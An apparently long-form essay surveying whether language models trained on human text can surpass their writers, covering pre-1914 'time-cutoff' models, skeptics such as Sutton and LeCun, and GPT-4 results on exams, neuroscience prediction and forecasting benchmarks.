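| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
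| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

A model that gets fewer than half of these questions right won't discover general relativity, whatever the physics journals of its time contained. The scores are poor because some of the questions assume modern knowledge, there is less old text to learn from, and software makes mistakes when it converts scanned pages to text. Levine and colleagues found that training on uncorrected scans was 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, and that simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

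Success would be hard to interpret too, because later text gets into the training data. A library may list a modern reprint under the original edition's date, or an old book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got into talkie. An earlier version could name the president in 1936 and list the laws he signed. Even a collection with no modern text could reflect some hindsight, if later librarians were more likely to preserve and scan the books that turned out to matter.

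Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their text. They also tried to prevent leaks during post-training, when developers often use answers written by modern models. Each of their example answers could contain only words from a passage published before 1914, plus a short list of common words like "the". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule. A modern model still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, though people checked them. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and after this training the smaller version wrote in listicles.

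The usual check for leaks is to measure how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to a model. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 events and found that surprise rose after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events and saw surprise rise in models trained on old text but stay fairly flat in a modern model. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, shows that a rise doesn't prove the training data is free of later text. Surprise began to rise before 1840 in that model, and it also rose in other models of old text, whether or not their training text stopped in 1840.

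More recent cutoffs are easier to enforce. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web pages. The researchers dated each text by the latest time anyone could have produced it, and built a new token vocabulary for each year to exclude later terms. These models analyse text but don't write it, so they couldn't propose a discovery in words, but the same dating method would work for models that can.

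Some text from after 1900 also leaked into the training data of the standard version of GPT-1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The card describes a stricter version trained further on physics texts. Its last planned stage is "discovery RL", a form of reinforcement learning. If a model made a discovery after that stage, it would be unclear how much was due to imitation.

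A cutoff date can also be the wrong place to put the limit. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that language models can't generate scientific data beyond what they trained on, and proposes a "Past Information Boundary" based on the dates of that training data. For new measurements, this is close to the data-processing argument. But the boundary doesn't work for consequences of what people have already written, because a theorem first proved in 2026 may follow from axioms published in 1900.

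### Two ways to ask about Venus

A model could know more than astronomers and still give their answers, just as a network could recognise a chess trap and still play into it. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts. One is a question, "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?", and the other is the start of a report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

If all astronomers used a theory that put Venus two degrees too far east every June, their forecasts would contain the mistake, but their records of where they saw Venus would not. A network that had found the real pattern in the records would predict both kinds of text accurately. It would answer a question about where Venus will be next June with the astronomers' mistaken forecast, because that is what an astronomer would write, but it would complete a report of a June observation with the true position. Someone who tested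 it only with direct questions would conclude that it could predict Venus's position no better than the astronomers.

The second prompt works because people write down where they see planets. Many subjects have no record of outcomes that is separate from what experts believe. If every historian has the same wrong idea about why an empire fell, a model has no log of observations to continue instead.

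The network would also have to find a pattern that the astronomers had missed. Cunningham thinks this could happen if the network had better priors, meaning the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond the data it has seen. There is some precedent with much simpler methods, since research going back to the 1950s found that basic statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few pieces of information. But Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people because of better priors. A network's priors can also be worse than people's, as the nonsensical laws of gravity show. Vafa and colleagues' network would probably do well on the second Venus prompt, since it predicts positions accurately, but it would be no help in calculating the force on a spacecraft.

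### The limit and the network

The best-known statement of the text-inference ceiling comes from the 2022 essay "Simulators" by the pseudonymous writer janus. According to janus, the upper bound on what a model can learn from the texts in a dataset is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", not the ability of the most capable author. That structure is everything the texts together imply about how the world works, including things none of the authors knew. But janus adds that this knowledge may be hard to extract.

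Even a perfect reader might infer less than this suggests, because the same text can be consistent with more than one world. By 1911 astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's theory didn't explain. General relativity accounts for the drift, but so would various changes to Newton's law or an unseen mass near the sun. A perfect reader in 1911 might have considered relativity and the alternatives but been unable to choose between them without new observations.

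A real network has much less time than a perfect reader, and it learns only what its design and training lead it to learn. The web contains many public keys for RSA, a common type of encryption, and each one determines its matching private key. A perfect reader could therefore work out all those private keys. But doing so means factoring the product of two very large primes, and training on more web pages wouldn't make that feasible. By janus's standard, the private keys are part of what the text implies, but a model could be far better than any human at mathematics and still be unable to work out any of them.

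## Which version do the skeptics hold?

People who doubt that language models can surpass us rarely say which ceiling they mean. They say that models only mimic, that text leaves out too much, or that a discovery can't come from data that doesn't contain it. They also differ on whether the limit applies to pretraining alone or to anything built on a language model.

### Imitation "in isolation"

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in 2025. They say that imitating people can reproduce many abilities "to a competent level", but that imitation "in isolation" hasn't produced superhuman intelligence in many important areas and probably can't.

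The words "in isolation" narrow the claim a good deal. One of their examples of going beyond imitation is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for superhuman agents. Their limit therefore applies to models that learn only from human text and human judgments.

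The skeptics are less clear about where they put the limit. "A competent level" sounds like the level of the average writer, or perhaps a good one. Elsewhere they write that agents trained in the current way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", which is the pooled-knowledge ceiling. They also write that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs "cannot be captured by existing human data", which sounds like a claim about what anyone could infer from text. The pooled-knowledge reading fits the paper best, because they mainly worry that a model without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

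Silver and Sutton illustrate this with an agent trained on the reasoning of earlier times. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem through spirits, a thousand years ago through God, and three hundred years ago through Newton's mechanics. They say that getting past each way of thinking took hypotheses, experiments and observation. That is true of science as a whole, but the person who makes the advance doesn't always do the experiments. Einstein developed relativity largely from results others had already published.

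Silver and Sutton describe another ceiling, set by what people can recognise. In much post-training, an expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so the model can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They contrast an expert's opinion of a cake recipe with a report from somebody who has eaten the cake. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but the move turned out to be excellent. A program rewarded for pleasing those commentators would have learned to avoid it. This ceiling is usually higher than the best-writer ceiling, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced.

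### Sutton's other objections

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, saying that language models are "about mimicking people" and can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. These two kinds of prediction overlap, because people write down a lot of what happens. For example, a model that accurately continues astronomers' observation records is predicting where Venus will be.

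Patel suggested that imitation could provide a starting point, since a model that already gets some answers right can learn from its successes. Sutton disagreed, saying that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so nothing to have prior knowledge about. When Patel pointed out that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is different because finding a proof is a goal, and because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves.

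When asked again why developers couldn't begin with a language model, Sutton conceded that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad". He objected on historical grounds, arguing that researchers who build human knowledge into their systems become attached to it and are overtaken by methods that rely on experience and computation.

AlphaGo's history supports both men. The version that beat Lee Sedol first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, so starting with imitation didn't prevent it from finding move 37. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat that version 100 games to none. Sutton's prediction could come true in the same way if language models surpass people and a different kind of system then overtakes them.

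Patel summarizes Sutton as arguing that language models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however large they become. This limit is separate from an imitation ceiling. A model could outperform every human on the day its training ended and still learn nothing afterward, and a model that kept learning from conversations with average people might never get far beyond them.

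In 2026 Sutton returned to imitation in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk for a workshop on AI and science. He begins with an old joke about a review that calls a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He says this applies exactly to generative AI, because a model's output is good when it is based on training data and novel when it is based on randomness, but "never both at the same time".

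Sutton explains the failure by dividing discovery into three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. Evolution works this way, and so does a scientist who tries several theories and keeps the one that fits the data. A language model produces variation because it samples its words at random. According to Sutton, pretraining leaves it with no way to evaluate what it produces, so it can't keep the best.

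Sutton's claim is narrower here than in the interview. He names several systems that find things both novel and good, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He also says that developers have augmented some language models in ways that make them more than generative AI. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes his target as "ordinary" generative AI, as opposed to models combined with search, verifiers or reinforcement learning. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) argues that Sutton's own counterexamples refute the part of his verdict aimed at language models. Claude Code runs on a language model, so if it can make discoveries, starting from imitation doesn't rule them out.

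Sutton's remarks later that year concerned the direction of research more than a fixed limit. In a July interview published on the Chinese news site Yicai (Jin, 2026), he said he was somewhat disappointed that the industry had spent eight years concentrating on human data. He welcomed the arrival of agents as a chance to return to learning from experience. In August, on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he called using synthetic training data "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*, he argued that no one can synthesise data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the world is tiny compared with the world. The same article notes that the objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start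 It Again* reports his estimate that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### LeCun's count of bytes

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, bases his case on the information that text leaves out. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Meta AI, Open Source, Limits of LLMs, AGI & the Future of AI*, he estimated that a language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the child has taken in 10¹⁵ bytes of visual information by then, fifty times as much data as the model's training text.

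These figures imply that a child takes in about 17 megabytes a second. At that rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives about a gigabyte and learns almost nothing. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, so the raw count greatly overstates how much there is to learn. Text has some repetition too, but far less. People who are blind from birth are also evidence against the argument, since they receive none of this visual data and still reach human-level intelligence.

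By 2026, the fiftyfold gap had disappeared from LeCun's figures. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports him saying that year that reading a model's training text would take about 400,000 years, and describes a small child as having seen about as much raw information as the largest models. The reading time had only slightly more than doubled, so LeCun was presumably also using a much lower estimate for vision. He still concluded, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

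The argument therefore seems to depend more on the kind of information in text than on the amount. Few people write down what happens when a full cup slides towards the edge of a table, because everybody knows. LeCun told Gamble that an intelligent system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models are "completely incapable" of this. He made exceptions for programming and mathematics.

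This is a form of the text-inference ceiling, but LeCun's standard is human-level intelligence in general, including an ordinary grasp of the physical world. A model that answered chemistry questions better than any chemist would not refute him if it still couldn't work out how to clear a table. The scope of his claim varies. The sentence about "just training on text" leaves room for a language model that also learns from video or from acting in the world. In an April 2026 lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he made a broader claim, dismissing the industry's bet on language models reaching human level as "complete BS". He is also promoting a rival approach through his company, AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion to build systems that predict the results of actions from images, video and other sensory data.

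### Meaning, libraries and good questions

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on language cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what somebody intends to communicate with it. In their best-known example, two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It manages the small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

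Bender and Koller's limit applies to training on any amount of text alone, so it is a low text-inference ceiling. They allow that other kinds of data could help. Their argument can be read as claiming that the octopus doesn't understand what it says, which might be true even if all its advice were excellent, or that it will give bad advice in an emergency. Only the second reading is a claim about ability. The example makes that reading look stronger than it is, because the octopus has overheard only two people's conversations, while a model trained on the web has learned from many accounts of people fending off bears.

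The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models with libraries and printing presses. She, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argued in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) that the models are cultural technologies, which pass on what people already know. They asked children, adults and models to pick a substitute for a missing tool. For example, someone without a compass could draw a circle by tracing the round bottom of a teapot. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass but would be useless here. Children were good at choosing the useful object, and the models tended to do worse. Gopnik developed the idea with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in a 2025 *Science* article that also compares the models with markets and bureaucracies.

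A library holds far more than any one of its writers knew, so this comparison fits the pooled-knowledge ceiling and is hard to reconcile with either lower ceiling. Gopnik and colleagues don't present the limit as permanent. The full title of the 2023 paper adds "(yet)" to the claim that the models cannot do these things.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, focuses on which questions a model asks. In the 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*, he recalls that he was an excellent student but a mediocre researcher, and explains that students do well by giving answers somebody already has. He argues that a scientist like Einstein or Copernicus questions what everyone else takes for granted, and that current training and testing produce models that are too agreeable to do this. A model could reach or pass the pooled-knowledge ceiling on every exam and still have the fault Wolf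 describes, because an exam supplies the questions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike those they trained on, and that they should be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He is often listed among people who believe in an imitation ceiling, but this main argument is about neural networks in general and would apply even to one trained on the writings of a superhuman author. If he is right, a model will be unreliable on unfamiliar problems, but its ability need not stop at a level set by its writers.

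### Accepting a limit and expecting rapid progress

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, accept a limit on human data but still expect AI to go far beyond people. They use "AGI" for AI at about human level and "ASI" for systems more capable than large organisations of people. They write that scaling up pretraining alone won't be enough for either, but they think progress could continue to accelerate because developers now add reinforcement learning, tools and extra computation when the model is used.

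Alexander Lerchner and his co-authors discuss his hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that a model trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine existing human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. It would inherit the idea of force, for example, but could not arrive at it from raw observations. Such a model could still prove new theorems and connect facts that nobody had connected. This limit would be above the pooled-knowledge ceiling but possibly below the text-inference ceiling, since a perfect reader might see that a new concept was needed to explain the data.

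To make the barrier plausible, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. They are surely right, but no person of that time could have done it either, because the theory was more than two centuries away. It would be fairer to ask whether the model could do what Newton did, which was to take the next step from Kepler's laws and Galileo's work on falling bodies.

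The hypothesis also has a stronger and a weaker form. Lerchner argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. If so, it isn't obvious that adding a different kind of computation would help. Yet Genewein and colleagues list interactive learning and reinforcement learning as possible remedies, which suggests the weaker claim that a model can't form such concepts from human writing alone.

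Even if the barrier is real, they don't expect it to stop progress. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Developers could therefore run millions of human-level systems within a few years and have them divide up problems as companies and research institutes do. Together, the systems might be superhuman even if none of them was a "vastly super-human genius".

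Someone can also hold the opposite combination of views, denying that human text imposes a limit while doubting that a particular method will get past human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the ceiling in principle, because predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. But in a March 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that he hadn't expected simply adding more layers to networks like GPT-4 to lead all the way to general intelligence, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had thought this approach would.

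### The positions side by side

| Who | Where the limit lies | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Cropley | Average writer | Models that choose probable words in the standard way |
| Silver and Sutton | Mostly pooled knowledge, with one passage closer to text inference | Learning from human text and human judgments alone |
| Sutton, 2025 interview | No fixed level; the models lack goals and don't keep learning | Anything that starts from a language model, with mathematics treated as different |
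| Sutton, 2026 talk | Nothing both new and good, closest to pooled knowledge | Learning from examples alone |
| LeCun | Text inference, below human level in general | Training on text; sometimes the whole language-model approach |
| Bender and Koller | Text inference | Training on text alone |
| Gopnik and co-authors | Pooled knowledge | The models of the time |
| Wolf | Pooled knowledge, with the emphasis on asking new questions | Current training and testing |
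| Marcus | None of the four; poor generalisation | Neural networks without symbolic methods |
| Genewein and colleagues | Existing human concepts, as a hypothesis | A single model trained mainly on human writing |
| Yudkowsky | Rejects the ceiling in principle | Text prediction |

The skeptics mostly hold the pooled-knowledge or text-inference ceiling. Only Cropley clearly defends the average-writer ceiling, and nobody in the table defends the best-writer ceiling, which says that a model can't outscore the best of its writers. That version appears mostly in the work of people arguing against it, such as janus and Zhang and colleagues. It may get so much attention because it is much easier to test than the others. But a chess model that beats the weak players it learned from doesn't contradict Sutton, LeCun or Gopnik.

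The skeptics add to the confusion by changing their claims. Sutton sometimes says that imitation can't produce discoveries and sometimes that it is a poor place to start. LeCun kept the same conclusion while the numbers behind it changed completely. Silver and Sutton make the most important change, from a claim about what humans know to a claim about what human data could reveal.

### From "not in the data" to "the model can't find it"

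The shortest form of the argument is that a new discovery isn't in the training data, so a model trained on that data can't make it. The premise is true by definition, because a result that someone has already written down isn't new.

The conclusion doesn't follow, and multiplication is a counterexample. There are about 4 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, and the training text contains perhaps 10¹³ tokens, so it can include the products of fewer than one in a billion of those pairs. A model that has learned long multiplication can still work out a product that nobody has written down.

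A defender would reply that this novelty is trivial, because the method is in the data even if the answer isn't. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim to say that a model can't produce a new method. A method's absence from the data doesn't prove that either. In the experiment by Finzi and colleagues, models learned to estimate missing probabilities although the program that generated their data never estimated anything.

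The short argument would also rule out human discoveries, such as Newton's law of universal gravitation, which was not in anything he had read. The argument therefore depends on some difference between the scientist and the model, and the skeptics propose several.

One difference is that a scientist can run an experiment. This matters for some discoveries and not for others, and Silver and Sutton's list includes both kinds. Whether a drug cures a disease usually depends on facts that no one has recorded, so a model with only the existing text can at best make a good guess. A new theorem needs no observations. A new technology is often in between, because the design may follow from known physics, but somebody has to build it to find out what the calculations missed.

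Genewein and colleagues' abstraction barrier adds another difference, the ability to form new concepts. It would explain why a model might miss something its data implied. But it is a hypothesis about how these networks learn, so it needs its own evidence, and the concept's absence from the data doesn't provide any.

In his 2026 talk, Sutton proposes a third: a scientist can tell a good idea from a bad one. His argument starts with a weak claim, that each output comes either from randomness, which makes it novel, or from the data, which makes it good, but "never both". A single output can draw on both. If a model picks two twelve-digit numbers at random and multiplies them correctly, the problem is new because the numbers were random, and the answer is right because of the model's training. Sutton himself says later in the talk that variation is always partly informed and partly blind, which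 is hard to reconcile with his first claim.

His point about evaluation is stronger. Suppose a model produces a correct proof of an open conjecture once in every thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one. But without a way to tell a correct proof from thousands of wrong ones, nobody has made the discovery, and a mathematician who picks an attempt at random still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a correct proof.

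An imperfect judge changes this considerably. If it accepts 90% of correct proofs and only 1% of wrong ones, about 8% of the accepted proofs will be correct, roughly eighty times the original rate. A mathematician might well be willing to read a dozen accepted proofs to find a correct one.

Sutton's claim that pretraining leaves a model with "no way at runtime to evaluate what it generates" is too strong. People write reviews, corrections and marked homework, and a model that can predict them can roughly judge its own work. Even the method in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which scores a base model's rewrites only by how probable they are, involves variation, evaluation and retention.

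However, a judge that learned from human reviewers will tend to share their blind spots. It would probably have marked down move 37, as the commentators did. When experts would wrongly reject an idea, Sutton is right that the model needs an independent goal, such as winning the game or producing a proof that passes a formal check, to show that they are mistaken.

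## Which version does the evidence from GPT-4-era models test?

From March 2023 to early 2025, the leading language models owed most of their ability to pretraining. Newer systems have beaten many of their scores, but those systems also learn from checked results, so the older models are a better test of what imitation can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's exam results seem to come mainly from pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average.

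### Exams, and who else took them

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on simulated versions of about thirty exams designed for people, without training it specifically for any of them. For most of the exams, OpenAI estimated where GPT-4's score would rank among those of human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | 169 out of 170 | 99th |
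| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 298 out of 400 | 90th |
| LSAT, for law school applicants | 163 | 88th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 out of 6 | 54th |
| AP Calculus BC, for high school students | 4 out of 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| Codeforces programming contests | rating of 392 | below 5th |

If test-takers were typical of the people who wrote the training text, an average-writer ceiling would keep GPT-4 near or below the median test-taker. GPT-4 scored far above the median on several exams. Its lowest percentiles were in programming contests, AP English Literature and the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students. This wide spread fits a mixture of writers whose weights change with the subject better than it fits one fixed level of ability, although the exams also differ in what they demand.

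GPT-4's bar exam result drew the most attention, but its percentile depends heavily on the comparison group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the reported 90th percentile roughly matches a chart of scores from a February sitting in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among first-time takers. Among those who passed, it is at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion.

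Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part at different temperatures and found no significant difference in GPT-4's scores. Lowering the temperature had helped the chess models play better than the weak players they learned from, but it evidently had little to do with GPT-4's lead over typical law graduates.

On a hard exam, a low mark can still earn a high percentile. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the text questions from that year's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. GPT-4 earned 49 of 229 marks. Scaled up to the whole exam, that is 77 out of 360, which would have put it between the 80th and 90th percentiles. About 97 marks were enough for the top tenth of candidates.

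A percentile compares a model with the people who took the test, so it bears only on the average-writer ceiling. At the 90th percentile, a tenth of the candidates did at least as well as the model. Even a score at the 100th percentile wouldn't test the best-writer ceiling, because the professors who write law textbooks don't take the bar exam with their students. The comparison with the average writer is also indirect, since the typical author of legal text online may know either more or less law than a candidate.

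GPT-4 was middling at mathematics, but by September 2025 language models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so GPT-4's level was not a lasting limit. Reinforcement learning contributed much to those scores, however.

### Broad knowledge against specialists

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The base version of GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answered 70.0%. OpenAI compared these scores with those of other models, not people.

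A test this broad favours a model over any one person. Suppose a specialist scores 90% in one subject and 45% in the other 56. The specialist's overall score is about 46%, far below GPT-4's 86.4%. But if GPT-4 scored 86.4% in every subject, 57 such specialists, one per subject, would each beat it in their own field. GPT-4 had therefore probably passed the best-writer ceiling on this test, if the best writer is the person with the highest overall score. Testing the pooled-knowledge ceiling requires comparing the model with a different specialist in each subject.

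*GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compares the two models on the 2021 in-service exam for plastic surgery trainees. GPT-3.5 got 51% right, which put it at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees. GPT-4 got 78% right and reached the 97th. Around 40 trainees did as well or better, and the qualified surgeons who write the textbooks didn't take the exam.

Cunningham reports a top model score of 84% on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics had scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist had scored 90%. The best systems of the time still scored below the medallist, but they were much closer to the medallist's score than to the student's.

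### Answer keys and leaked questions

People who write exam questions normally know the answers, so the pooled-knowledge ceiling on an exam like the surgeons' is close to 100%. A model can reach that ceiling but has almost no room to exceed it.

Tests that use human labels as the correct answers have a worse problem, because a model loses points wherever it is right and the labellers were wrong. Suppose people label 100 photographs according to whether they contain a dog, and get five wrong. A model that is right about every photograph will score 95%, while one that copies every label, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

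Cunningham points out that many standard benchmarks for images and speech work this way, so researchers might not notice a model overtaking people. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs, where the photographer knows whether a dog was there, or blurring clear ones. Some tasks have no independent answer. A sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so it's hard to see how a model could understand it better than everyone.

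Test questions can also appear in the training text. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems were in GPT-4's training data, so it scored each exam with and without those problems and reported the lower result. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had also got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left that benchmark out. The JEE Advanced result avoids most of this risk because the exam paper came out only in June 2023.

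Leaked test answers can make a model seem to pass the best-writer ceiling, because a model that has memorised an exam's answers can beat every candidate without any skill in the subject. But somebody wrote those answers down, so memorising them can't take a model past what its writers knew between them. A test of the pooled-knowledge ceiling needs questions that nobody could answer with certainty when the training text was written, such as questions about unpublished experiments or future events.

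### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the real abstract, and guessing would score 50%.

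Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists, ranging from predoctoral students to faculty, averaged 63.4%. When the researchers counted just the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the question, human accuracy rose only to 66.2%. Every model beat the human average in every branch of neuroscience.

The researchers measured how predictable each version of the abstract was to a model and took the more predictable one as the model's choice, so the models never answered a question in words. As with the unfinished report about Venus, completing a text may bring out more of what a model has learned than a direct question does. That could explain why base models scored about three percentage points higher than versions trained for conversation.

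BrainBench is strong evidence against an average-writer ceiling for neuroscientists. It is weaker evidence about the best individual, because each person answered only about six questions. If all 171 participants had a true accuracy of 63.4%, about 6% of them, or around 11 people, would get six out of six by luck alone.

The pooled-knowledge ceiling is the most interesting version here, because nobody knew the results until somebody ran the experiments. The 66.2% figure is meant to approximate the accuracy of the best-informed person on each question, and the models beat it by 15 points. But people are poor judges of their own expertise, and the models' lead might come from combining many noisy opinions. If 11 neuroscientists voted on each question, and each had an independent 63.4% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 82% of the time. Real neuroscientists share training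 and assumptions, so their vote would probably be less accurate.

These scores could have been inflated if the models had seen the test articles in training, so Luo and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have circulated as drafts. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test articles removed, also beat the human experts.

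That small model also raises a doubt about what the test measures. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience text written backwards. The 124-million-parameter version matched the experts, and the 774-million-parameter version beat them. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a repeat of the test, in which forward and backward models again did about equally well and larger models did better. GPT-2 models of these sizes can't hold a sensible conversation about the brain, whichever way their training text runs. Their success may reflect regularities in how neuroscientists' methods and findings go together, rather than anything like a theory of the brain. These regularities are more than local habits of phrasing, because accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that contained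 the results.

Models and people also found different questions hard. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later combined their judgments, and used 100 further questions that GPT-4 had helped to write. On BrainBench, the combination beats either group alone. If the models had already absorbed everything useful the experts knew, adding the experts' answers wouldn't have helped.

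GPT-4 had a similar success in behavioural science. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models and 119 experts to forecast the effects found in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The experts' figure is for their combined forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. But this was a single study, and matching the combined forecast doesn't show that GPT-4 knew something none of the experts knew.

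### Forecasting events

Forecasts avoid two of the measurement problems, because actual events determine the answers and the answers can't be in the training text. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Giving 70% to something that then happens scores 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

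The early results were mixed. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a 2023 experiment found that GPT-4 did no better in a live forecasting tournament than answering 50% to every question. The next year, the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced an ongoing test that includes superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and found that the models of the time did worse than the superforecasters.

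*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports forecasting scores of 0.131 for GPT-4, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5 had therefore passed something like the average-writer ceiling but had not matched the best human forecasters.

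The gap has since almost closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the systems are being compared with old human results. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, since superforecasters are its business, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

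In another series of contests, humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Ranked individually, however, professionals took the top four places, although luck should have favoured a bot for first place because there were 274 bots and only ten professionals. In a different Metaculus contest, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found a bot in the lead and bots in five of the top ten places that August.

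Prediction markets are a rough stand-in for pooled knowledge, because a price combines what many traders know. ForecastBench gives forecasters on its main leaderboard the market price for some questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 people, groups and systems that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had beaten the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A price works more like a committee than like the best-informed person on each question, so its accuracy can be below or above the pooled-knowledge ceiling. But a forecaster that can't beat the price has given no evidence of knowing more than the traders together.

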